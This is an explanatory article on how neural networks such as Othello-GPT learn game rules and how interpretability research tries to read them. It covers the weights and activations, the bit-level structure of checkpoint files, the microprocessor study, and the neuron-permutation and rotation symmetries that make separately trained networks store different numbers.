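# Why the rules of a game are hard to read inside a neural network, and how interpretability methods recover them

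## What does it mean for a network to learn a game's rules?

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes these numbers little by little until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. Networks trained this way on records of board games can follow the rules almost without error, even though nobody gave them the rules and nothing in the finished file resembles a rule. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a network, what computation the network performs. One of its standard examples is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

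Whether such a network has learned the rules depends on what counts as a rule and where in the network a rule could be.

### The parts of a game

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a game as a triplet (B₀, V, U). B₀ is the starting position. The legality rule V takes a position and returns the set of legal moves. The update rule U takes a move and a position and returns the resulting position. (Both rules also depend on whose turn it is, which the notation leaves implicit.) After the moves m₁, …, mₖ, the position is Bₖ = U(mₖ, Bₖ₋₁), and the legal next moves are V(Bₖ).

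An Othello position specifies whether each of the board's 64 squares is empty or holds a black or white disc. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black moves first. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5, the four central squares (letters name the columns and numbers the rows). To move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that it traps an unbroken line of opposing discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. All the discs that the new disc traps then change colour. A player must move if possible and otherwise misses a turn. When neither player can move, the game ends and the player with more discs wins.

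In Othello, Black has four possible first moves: C4, D3, E6 and F5. If Black plays C4, the white disc on D4 is caught between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White can then play C3, C5 or E3. If White plays C3, the disc on D4 is caught again, this time on the diagonal between C3 and E5, and it turns white. The record of the game so far is "C4, C3". D4 has changed colour twice but will never appear in the record, because it was occupied from the start and discs can only be placed on empty squares.

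That gap between the record and the board makes the game interesting as a learning problem. A single move can flip discs far away, and in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda considers computing the position from a list of moves much harder in Othello than in chess.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) splits the legality rule into three conditions: the square is empty, the new disc flanks at least one disc, and the move belongs to the player whose turn it is. In the starting position, Black may not play D4 because it is occupied, A1 because a disc there would flank nothing, or E3 because a disc there would flank another only if White played it.

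### What Othello-GPT receives and what it predicts

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence and each move as a word. The vocabulary has 60 words, one for every square except the four in the centre. The network receives only the sequence of moves, without a board, colours or coordinates, so nothing in the input marks "C4" and "C5" as neighbours.

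The computation begins with a lookup. For each move the network fetches a vector of 512 numbers, the embedding of that move. This vector is the start of what researchers call the residual stream, a running vector at each place in the move list. Eight layers then add to it in turn. Each layer has two stages, which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write as

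x_mid = x + Σₕ Attₕ(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The first line is attention, in which eight heads bring in information from the vectors of earlier moves. This is the only stage where the network can combine one move with another. The second line is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The online series Transformer Circuits Thread describes both stages as "reading" from the residual stream and "writing" back to it by addition. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into 60 scores, and the softmax formula turns these into probabilities for the next move.

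Cao and colleagues report that the network has 25.3 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all of them are in the eight layers. In the standard GPT layout, a layer of width 512 has 4 × 512² weights for attention and 8 × 512² for the MLP, about 3.1 million in total, so eight layers have about 25.2 million.

Training starts from random weights. At every point in every game, the procedure compares the network's probabilities with the move that came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that move more probable. Li and colleagues did this with two collections of games. One held about 140,000 games from human championships. The other, which most later studies use, held 20 million games in which a computer picked each move at random from the legal ones.

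Because each move is chosen at random from the legal ones, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every other move none. Before Black's first move, that means one quarter for each of four squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the trained network as having learned a uniform distribution over legal moves. In the notation above, the target of training is the set V(Bₖ), and each move in the training data is one random sample from it. This version of Othello-GPT learns which moves are legal but not which are good, so it would play very poorly.

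How closely the network follows the rules depends on the measure. Li and colleagues checked only the network's most probable move, in games it had not seen in training. That move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training and 5.17% for the version trained on championship games. Cao and colleagues added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves. The total stays low for most of the game but rises towards the end, reaching 7.1% at move 58, where a move drawn at random from the network's output would be illegal about one time in fourteen. Chawla and colleagues trained a network of the same shape from scratch and scored its whole probability distribution. It reached 0.995 on a scale where 0 means guessing evenly among all squares and 1 means matching the true probabilities perfectly.

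To test whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, about a quarter of the game tree, from the training set. They then trained again on 20 million games from the remainder, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. They concede that some test positions may have come up in training through a different order of moves. But the network receives only moves, not positions, so a memorised list of moves would not have helped it. The test rules out rote storage of games but does not show what the network does instead.

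### Rules in the weights, positions in the activations

In a hand-written Othello program, the rules are easy to find. A variable, perhaps called `board`, holds 64 entries, one function lists the legal moves, and another flips the discs. Anyone who can read the language can find the line that does the flipping, delete it, and get a game without flips. Game programs have kept an explicit position since the field began. Marcus recalls in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that Alan Turing's 1949 chess program was built around a model of the game that it updated after every move.

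Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, contrasts machine learning with "explicit programming of every rule". Training set the values of Othello-GPT's 25.3 million weights but did not label any of them. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that remain when the readable source code is gone. In this comparison, the architecture is the machine that runs the program. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that a program's variables correspond roughly to neurons or combinations of neurons, and its state while running corresponds to the network's activations. It also notes that a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code.

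Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They change with every move, unlike the weights, which stay the same from game to game. For a full-length input of 59 moves, the residual stream alone has some 30,000 activations after each layer.

D4 is white after "C4, C3" but not after "C4" alone. The weights are identical in both cases, so if the network represents that fact, it does so in the activations. The rule that a new disc must flank an opposing disc holds in every game, and only the weights carry over from one game to the next. The rules must therefore be in the weights, in how they produce activations from a list of moves and turn those activations into predictions. The same goes for the starting position, which is constant and never appears in the input.

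Researchers can study a network's weights or its activations, and the methods differ. Nanda and colleagues used both to study how the network registers that a square is no longer empty. Using only the weights, without running a game, they multiplied each move's embedding by the matrices of the first layer's attention heads and compared the result with the direction in the residual stream that marks the square as empty. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 over the 60 squares, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. This relation holds whatever the game. To observe particular heads carrying it out, the researchers took 4,569 partial games that contained a certain move, swapped that move for another, and recorded how each head's output changed.

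Training tests only whether the network turns a list of moves into the right set of legal next moves. It never tests U, V or the position Bₖ separately. A programmer would compute the position and then apply the legality rule to it, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* attributes the same two steps to the network, but any other method that gave the right answer would satisfy the training target equally well. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot replay the game by applying the update rule to one position after another, since that would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. Even a network that gets every position right may therefore have no component that matches the update rule as a person would write it.

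### Two meanings of "world model"

Much of the literature discusses these questions under the heading of "world models", and the term has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In interpretability research, learning a game's rules usually means representing the game's current state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a precise version. The activations in the middle of a network contain a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps them to the state of the world, which for Othello is the position. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position itself from whatever trace of the moves it found. A further condition is that no equally simple function gets the same answer directly from the input. In Othello, a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name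 is in the move list, so we would learn little about the network by finding occupancy in its activations. A disc's colour can't be read off the move list so simply, as D4 showed.

This definition does not require the ability to simulate, but it does require more than correct behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a program that perfectly predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They see no use in saying that this program has a model of the game.

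In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, "world model" has the other meaning, a simulator. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes its core function as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. For a board game, this is a learned version of U.

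A network can have one kind without the other. Othello-GPT outputs move probabilities, not boards, so it is not a simulator in this sense, but researchers can read the board position from its activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that a network built as a simulator does not necessarily contain a world model by their definition.

Chawla and colleagues think that recent interpretability work has converged on the representational meaning. There is no such agreement outside that field, and Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, finds no single accepted definition of a world model. Mitchell describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that runs from a lookup table through a static map and an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets) to a full simulator, which can also be used to work out what would happen if something were different. Quanta Magazine's *‘World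 Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose 1943 description is closer to the simulator: a "small-scale model" of reality in the head that lets an organism try out alternatives.

The representational meaning only partly answers the question of rules. If the activations contain the position, something in the weights computes it, but finding the position in the activations does not show how.

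### Why researchers use games

Nobody can write down the complete state of affairs behind a sentence of ordinary text, so a claim to have found that state in a network's activations is hard to check. For Othello, a short program gives the exact position and legal moves after any list of moves, so researchers can check their reading of the network square by square. Li and colleagues chose Othello over chess because its rules and positions are simpler, while the number of possible games is still far too large to memorise. Researchers can also change one rule and train again. In one variant from Chawla and colleagues, a move flips only the outermost two discs of a trapped line. The starting position and the rule for which moves are legal stay the same, so any difference in what the network learns comes from the update rule.

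Games are a less realistic setting, and Nanda warns against extrapolating too confidently from Othello-GPT to language models. Othello is a far simpler world than language, and it has a known correct solution. The network also probably has more weights than the task requires, whereas he thinks language models always have fewer than they need.

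## Why does a saved model or saved game state look like noise?

Training Othello-GPT produces only its 25.3 million weights. Researchers save such weights in a file called a checkpoint, and anyone who opens one in a text editor will see some readable text followed by many pages of junk characters. The characters look like junk partly because of how computers store fractions, and a little arithmetic converts them to ordinary decimals. But the result is a very long list of small numbers, which is no easier to read as a set of rules for Othello.

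### What the file contains

Safetensors is a common checkpoint format. According to its documentation on Docs.rs, the first 8 bytes give the length of a header, which follows as plain text. For each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one weight matrix), the header lists the name, number type, shape and the positions where the tensor's data begin and end. The rest of the file is the numbers, packed end to end.

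The header can also hold free text under the key `__metadata__`, according to Docs.rs' *safetensors* page. This text may be very short. A post on Zenn, a site for programmers, prints the start of the header of SmolLM-135M, a small language model, where the only metadata is the label "pt". The first tensor is named `model.embed_tokens.weight` and has 49,152 rows and 576 columns of 32-bit numbers. It runs from byte 0 to byte 113,246,208, which is 49,152 × 576 × 4.

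A checkpoint contains names, but only for whole arrays. An eight-layer network like Othello-GPT has roughly a hundred arrays, so each name covers a couple of hundred thousand numbers on average. The name gives the array's place in the network, such as the second MLP matrix of the third layer, and doesn't refer to anything in Othello.

### One number, decoded by hand

Suppose the data begin with the bytes 4C 3D (in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits). A text editor would show them as "L=". If the header gives the type as BF16, the two bytes are one number in the bfloat16 format, which most recent large language models use, as Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, note. It has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, and its value is

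(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128)

The file stores the low byte first, so the number is 3D4C, or 0 01111010 1001100 in binary. The sign bit is 0, so the weight is positive. The exponent is 122, so the scale is 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. The fraction is 76, which gives 1 + 76/128 = 1.59375. The weight is therefore 1.59375/32, about 0.0498.

The value of the two bytes depends on the number type used to read them. In FP16, the other common 16-bit format, with 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, they would represent about 1.324. As a whole number, they would represent 15,692.

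Once we have 0.0498, there is nothing more to decode. The weight's row and column in its matrix determine which activation the network multiplies by 0.0498 and which sum it adds the product to. That fully describes what the number does, and the description would be much the same for any other weight in the matrix.

### Where the randomness comes from

Training usually starts with random weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the finished weights still form roughly a bell curve. In *To Compress or Not?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to each trained weight being the sum of a great many random-looking updates. Such sums tend towards a small family of bell-like distributions, some with heavier tails than the normal curve.

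Work on compressing model files has measured how random the bits are. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. If the value x occurs with frequency p(x), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

in bits, and no code that treats each value separately can use fewer bits on average. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A field that always holds the same value has an entropy of 0.

In *NeuralZip*, Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of each of the three bfloat16 fields in several models. The sign had about 1 bit out of 1 and the fraction about 6.97 out of 7, so both were almost as unpredictable as coin flips. The exponent had between 2.69 and 3.35 bits out of 8. Zhang and colleagues got about 2.6 bits for the exponents in a set of language models. In *ZipNN*, Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) found that only around 40 of the 256 possible exponent values occur, and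 that the 12 most common cover almost 99.9% of the weights.

A normal distribution is enough to produce this pattern. The initial weights of GPT-type networks are commonly drawn from one with a standard deviation of 0.02. About 32% of the draws have a size between 1/64 and 1/32, so they share one exponent. Another 26% fall between 1/128 and 1/64, 15% fall in the band below that, and hardly any exceed 1/16. The entropy of the exponent is about 2.5 bits. Within each band the curve is fairly flat, so the fraction bits are close to uniform.

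Those figures describe an untrained network, and they nearly match the measurements from trained language models, so the one regularity in the file is not a sign of knowledge. Its cause is still debated. Bravo and colleagues suspect the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes of the weights. But when they tracked four kinds of network over their first 1,000 updates, the exponent entropy stayed fairly steady under two popular optimizers, AdamW and Muon, and rose more under Adam in some of the networks. That fits better with a narrow range that exists before training. Yang and colleagues derive a range of 1.6 to 2.67 bits for the normal curve, but their proof applies a formula for very large weights to very small ones, where it doesn't hold.

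In a hex viewer, which shows a file byte by byte, the exponents make a faint stripe. The second byte of each pair holds the sign and the top seven bits of the exponent. If the weights follow the bell curve above, about nine in ten have one of six values in that byte: 3B, 3C and 3D for positive weights, and BB, BC and BD for negative ones. The first byte holds mostly fraction bits, and all its values occur about equally often.

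Compression software can remove the stripe but little else. A 16-bit weight can be stored in about 10.6 bits, with 1 for the sign, 2.6 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. Zhang and colleagues came close to this limit when they compressed Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, from 811.71 to 551.22 gigabytes without changing a single bit of its outputs. Hershcovitch and colleagues compressed bfloat16 models to about 66% of their original size. The exponents shrank to about 33% and the remaining bits hardly shrank at all. Models with 32-bit weights, where the exponent is only a quarter of each number, shrank to about 83%. Yang and colleagues reduced even models that store each weight in 8 bits by 9.8% to 26.9%.

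### Looking random and saying nothing

A file can look like noise because it holds a lot of information for its size. If we compress the text of the Othello rules, the result looks random because compression removes the predictable patterns, but decompressing it restores every word. A file of a million zeros, by contrast, looks orderly but contains almost no information.

These statistics have little to do with what a network can do. Hershcovitch and colleagues shuffled a model's weights at random and compressed the exponents again, and the compression ratio changed by no more than 0.05%. Entropy depends only on how often each value occurs, so shuffling doesn't change it. But shuffling would wreck the network, because its ability depends on which value sits where.

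The order does have some pattern. Bravo and colleagues found that coding neighbouring exponents in pairs saves between 0.007 and 0.235 bits per exponent, and that different stretches of one model can have quite different mixes of exponents. But they could also reuse one model's coding tables on a related model, which increased the compressed size of the exponents by 0.01 to 4.90 percentage points. Most of the pattern is evidently common to many networks, so it can't distinguish a model of Othello from a model of something else.

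Not every unpredictable bit matters to the behaviour, either. Some of the most popular models have weights that were rounded after training. In one, T5 Base, Hershcovitch and colleagues found that the lower two bytes of each four-byte number compressed to nothing, and people use the model as it is. But rounding can lower a model's performance. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which storing the numbers of a small reasoning model in 8 bits lowered its average score from 48.82% to 44.29%. Entropy measures how many bits it takes to reproduce the exact numbers, but we can't tell from a compression ratio how many of those bits have anything to do with the rules of a game.

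### What the file leaves out

Hershcovitch and colleagues describe a model as arrays of numbers plus the code that turns them into a function, and they say the code takes up negligible space. For Othello-GPT, this code multiplies matrices, applies attention and adds vectors. It contains nothing about discs or flipping, and with different sizes filled in, it would run a network trained on English text. Interpreting the outputs also requires a list, kept outside the weights, that pairs the 60 words of the vocabulary with the 60 squares. Without it, the outputs would be probabilities for word 17 or word 42, and nobody would know which squares those words meant.

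Anyone with the weights, the code and the vocabulary can run Othello-GPT. To read it, we would also want a list that pairs weights or activations with parts of the game. No such list exists, because training doesn't label the numbers it sets. In Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, the researcher Thomas Fel objects to the usual "black box" label, saying "I think of it more as a glass box." He says that all the numbers are visible, but we don't know yet what they mean.

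The difference in size from an ordinary program is enormous. A plain Othello program, with a board, a test for legal moves and a routine that flips discs, takes about forty lines, or some 2 kilobytes of text. At 4 bytes per weight, Othello-GPT takes about 101 megabytes, roughly 50,000 times as much. Storing it in bfloat16 would halve that, and lossless compression would take off another third. (Both also need supporting software to run, so the comparison is only between the parts that are specific to Othello.)

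The network's file can be 50,000 times larger than the program without containing 50,000 times as much information about Othello, because it records one exact set of weights when many others would give the same predictions. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the output. Someone looking for the flipping rule still has to search 50,000 times as much data in the file as in the forty-line program.

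### Three ways to save a game in progress

A saved game, unlike a checkpoint, is a record of one moment, and here too some files are readable and others aren't.

A hand-written Othello program might save its position as text, with entries such as `"to_move": "white"` and `"D4": "black"`. The programmer chose the names, so a reader can tell what each entry means.

An emulator, a program that imitates an old games console, saves a copy of the console's memory. For the Atari 2600, that copy is 128 bytes, or 128 unlabelled numbers, and according to a contributor to a forum on AtariAge, the games follow no common standard for arranging them. But within each game, a programmer decided which byte would hold the player's position, and the game's code relies on that decision, so anyone who can follow the code can recover the layout.

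In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand, Racah and colleagues did this for 22 games. They worked from source code and commented disassemblies, in which hobbyists had turned the machine code back into instructions and added notes. Their Atari Annotated RAM Interface names 308 variables, from the ball in Pong to the oxygen meter in Seaquest. A University of Stuttgart notebook, *Get RAM state of Montezuma's Revenge*, shows its output for one moment of that game: room 15, player at x = 46 and y = 235, one life. The score is spread over three entries, 1, 8 and 0, so a reader needs to know both where the bytes are and how to combine them. A copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms points to a single file that lists where each variable is stored in memory, which lets a reader make sense of the 128 numbers.

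The third kind of saved game comes from a neural network that simulates a game. The network carries a latent state from step to step, a vector that summarises what has happened so far. One can save this vector and load it later to continue the game, as with an emulator. But no programmer chose where in the vector to store the score. Training requires only that later computation can use the vector, which it can whether the score sits in one entry or is spread over all of them.

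Anand and colleagues faced this problem with their own networks, which turned each Atari screen into 256 numbers. To find out whether these numbers contained variables such as the player's position, they trained a linear classifier for each variable on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others. With their own training method, the average F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.96 in Bowling but 0.58 in Boxing. An untrained network scored 0.48 and 0.19, so part of the success did not come from training the network. The researchers could read the networks' numbers only because the annotated memory gave them labels for the same frames.

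### A complete recording of a chip

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network for as many inputs as they like, and enough data might make up for the missing labels. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this idea on a machine that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor virtually identical to the one in the Atari console. Other researchers had photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulator accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording simulated 10 seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with access to the state of every transistor at every step. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience and compared the results with the textbook account, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and passes numbers between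 registers and an arithmetic unit built from adders.

In the method closest to an experiment, the researchers damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time into the "on" state, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 186 were necessary for exactly one game. Each transistor is a small part of some general function such as addition, so none of these is a "Donkey Kong transistor" dedicated to a single game. A game can fail without one because its opening seconds happen to use that function.

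Watching the transistors led to similar mistakes. Some switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as cells in the visual system respond to light. But Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting brightness. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. Averages over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information flowed.

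Some results were correct. Granger causality, a method that checks whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. For Pitfall, it missed the real influence in the opposite direction. Another method, non-negative matrix factorization, described the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six patterns. Several of these closely followed real signals, including the chip's clock and the line that switches between reading and writing memory. A standard method could therefore find important variables in the recordings without prior information about them. But none of the methods revealed the organisation of the chip, with its instructions, registers and adders. Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data was "in no way sufficient" for understanding.

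The study has limits, several of which the researchers mention. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only the games starting up. The researchers couldn't isolate one computation, for instance by making the chip do the same sum over and over, and they think the damage experiments would have meant much more if they had. They also tested what they call the "naïve use" of each method.

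The 6502 also differs from Othello-GPT in that the rules of Donkey Kong are in the program on the cartridge rather than in the chip. The transistors would be the same for any game, so the chip corresponds to a network's architecture, not its weights. A perfect account of the 6502 would explain how it runs a program but would not include any of the rules of Donkey Kong.

Still, the warning applies to activations. A neuron that responds to some feature of the board may have no part in computing it, and a neuron whose removal causes illegal moves may serve a much more general purpose. Jonas and Kording remark that if they had known the processor contained adders, they could have searched for them. Researchers who study Othello-GPT do know the rules they are looking for, and they can also choose pairs of games that differ in a single disc.

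## Why do two networks that know the same rules store different numbers?

If we train Othello-GPT twice from different random starting weights, both copies will predict legal moves almost perfectly, but their weights will look nothing alike. Some of that difference is meaningless, because many changes to a network's weights leave all its outputs unchanged. These changes are called symmetries, and they include reordering the neurons and rotating the activations.

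### Reordering neurons

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Neuron A has incoming weights (2, −1) and outgoing weight 3. Neuron B has incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weight −2. For the input (1, 1), A computes 1 and B computes 2, so the output is 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1.

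If we swap the neurons so that B comes first in the file, the incoming weights change from 2, −1, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 2, −1, and the outgoing weights from 3, −2 to −2, 3. The output is −2 × 2 + 3 × 1, which is still −1. It's unchanged for every other input too, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. But each neuron's outgoing weight must move with it. If we swapped only the incoming weights, the output would be 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4.

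A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Each MLP in Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons, and 2,048! is about 10⁵⁸⁹⁴. We can reorder the neurons in each of the eight layers independently, so more than 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰ different weight files produce exactly the same play.

### Rotating activations

Suppose a vector of activations h has two entries. The first is 1 if C3 is occupied and 0 if it's empty, and the second encodes D3 the same way. The next layer uses only the first entry, so its weights are W = (1, 0), and the product Wh is 1 exactly when C3 is occupied.

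To turn h by 30 degrees, we multiply it by the matrix R, whose rows are (0.866, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.866). We also replace W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged. The new weights are (0.866, 0.5).

| Occupied squares | h | Rh | Output from Rh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| C3 | (1, 0) | (0.866, 0.5) | 1 |
| D3 | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.866) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0.366, 1.366) | 1 |

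The output is the same in all four cases. In general, (WRᵀ)(Rh) = W(RᵀR)h = Wh, because Rᵀ undoes the rotation R. But the first entry, which used to mean "C3 is occupied", now takes four different values. The vector still encodes whether C3 is occupied, but along a slanted direction instead of in one entry.

The angle can take any value, so this network has infinitely many versions. A rotation of Othello-GPT's 512-entry residual stream has 130,816 independent angles.

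### Where a transformer allows these changes

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, set out which changes each part of a transformer allows.

| Part | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| Neurons of an MLP | Reordering |
| Attention heads of a layer | Reordering |
| Vectors inside one attention head | Any invertible matrix, with its inverse on the other side |
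| Residual stream | Rotation and reflection |

MLP neurons don't allow rotation because their nonlinear function acts on each number separately. In the example above, replacing negative entries with zero would turn (−0.5, 0.866) into (0, 0.866), and the output for "only D3 occupied" would be 0.433 instead of 0. (Some functions, including that one, also allow certain ways of splitting a neuron into several.)

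In an attention head, how strongly one move attends to another depends only on the product of two matrices, called the query and key matrices. There is no nonlinear function between them, so a change to one can cancel a change to the other. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses this freedom to bring separately trained models closer together before merging them.

The residual stream connects the whole network, so, as *ARO* (2026) explains, a rotation there has to use the same matrix R in the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix. The one possible obstacle is normalisation, which rescales the running vector before it enters a layer. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm, an older version, first subtracts the average of the entries, which depends on the axes. But Theus and colleagues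 show that the neighbouring matrices can absorb this subtraction, after which the rotation works as before.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a language model with 200 million weights and RMSNorm, and applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model's average prediction error, or loss, barely changed from about 3.02. Retraining the model from a different random start changed it much more.

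### Why some axes stand out anyway

A few entries in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong signal would normally spread over all the entries. In Elhage and colleagues' model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 entries reached extreme values in a typical layer. A random rotation removed the statistical trace of these outliers.

Something must have favored the original axes. The researchers replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, and the outliers remained. They also found strong evidence against rounding errors as the cause. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimizer. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-weight model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent plus momentum. They measured outliers by excess kurtosis, which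 is 0 for a bell curve. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Adam gives the axes a special role because it scales each weight's update separately. Suppose the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, is (1, 0). Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so, ignoring overall step size and sign, it moves along (1, 0). If we rotate the problem by 30 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.866, 0.5), but Adam moves along (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the first axis. The step taken by plain gradient descent would turn by exactly 30 degrees.

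Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. They remained equivalent under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they stopped computing the same function at the first step. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

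Adam may also benefit from the usual axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a model less well when a rotation mixes all of the model's weights. Elhage and colleagues found no such drop in performance, but they rotated only the residual stream.

None of this gives entry 17 a fixed meaning. As Singh notes, Adam still works the same way if the axes are reordered or their signs are flipped. The random starting weights don't favor any entry either, so nothing makes training store "C3 is occupied" in entry 17 instead of entry 400, or give it an entry of its own. The same is true of the latent state of a game simulator, unless its designers reserve entries for particular facts.

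### How well separately trained networks match

A list of which residual stream direction stands for each square in one Othello network shouldn't fit a network from another training run. Theus and colleagues give indirect evidence for this from two small language models with six layers and the same width as Othello-GPT. They calculated the rotation that best mapped one model's residual stream onto the other's, and its angles were spread almost evenly around the full circle, so the second model's axes had no visible relation to the first's. But a good rotation can reveal a close match. Chawla and colleagues used one to raise the similarity between two codings of Othello's moves from 0.03 to 0.98.

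Researchers can test such a match by averaging the weights of the two networks. Without alignment, the averaged network usually performs poorly, even when one network is a copy of the other with its neurons reordered. In the two-neuron example, averaging the original and swapped versions gives both neurons incoming weights (1.5, 0) and outgoing weight 0.5. The output for (1, 1) is then 1.5, although both versions gave −1. Researchers measure the damage as a loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss of any weighted average of the two networks exceeds the same weighted average of their separate losses.

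Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, wrote three algorithms that reorder one network's neurons to match another's. They used these to merge separately trained ResNets, a type of image-recognition network, on a standard set of small pictures with no barrier, meaning no rise in loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights. They also give a counterexample showing that reordering can't always remove the barrier.

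Reordering alone usually doesn't remove the barrier between two transformers. When Verma and Elbayad reordered only the residual stream in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024), their computed orders gave barriers of at least 7.34, compared with 4.95 for the original order. Theus and colleagues also allowed rotations in the residual stream. The barrier between their two language models was 4.35 without alignment, 1.58 with only reordering in the residual stream, and 0.41 with rotation. For two image transformers, it fell from 1.69 to zero.

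A low barrier is weaker evidence than it seems that two networks compute their answers in the same way. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies merged networks in which the two original computations run side by side, almost independently. Such a network could work well even if the original networks computed their answers differently.

### Seven language models trained on Othello

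Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, compared networks with much larger differences in design. They trained GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on Othello moves, with and without earlier training on text. When trained on the full set of about 23.8 million random games, every model's most probable next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With 2,000 games, the models without earlier training had error rates of 35.6% to 73.6%. Training on text first often made the results worse.

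The harder test was to produce two moves in a row. Even with the full collection, the models without earlier training failed in 2.8% to 5.5% of cases.

Yuan and Søgaard took the vectors from each model's last layer at the same points in the same games. They fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to another's, then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and the second model's own, where 100% means the vectors point the same way. In a second version, they fitted the map without using information about which vectors came from the same point in a game. Over seven pairs of models, the scores ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%. On random games in the first version, GPT-2 and BART scored 93.1%, while LLaMA-2 and Mistral scored 74.2%.

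Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a shared model of the board than earlier studies had.

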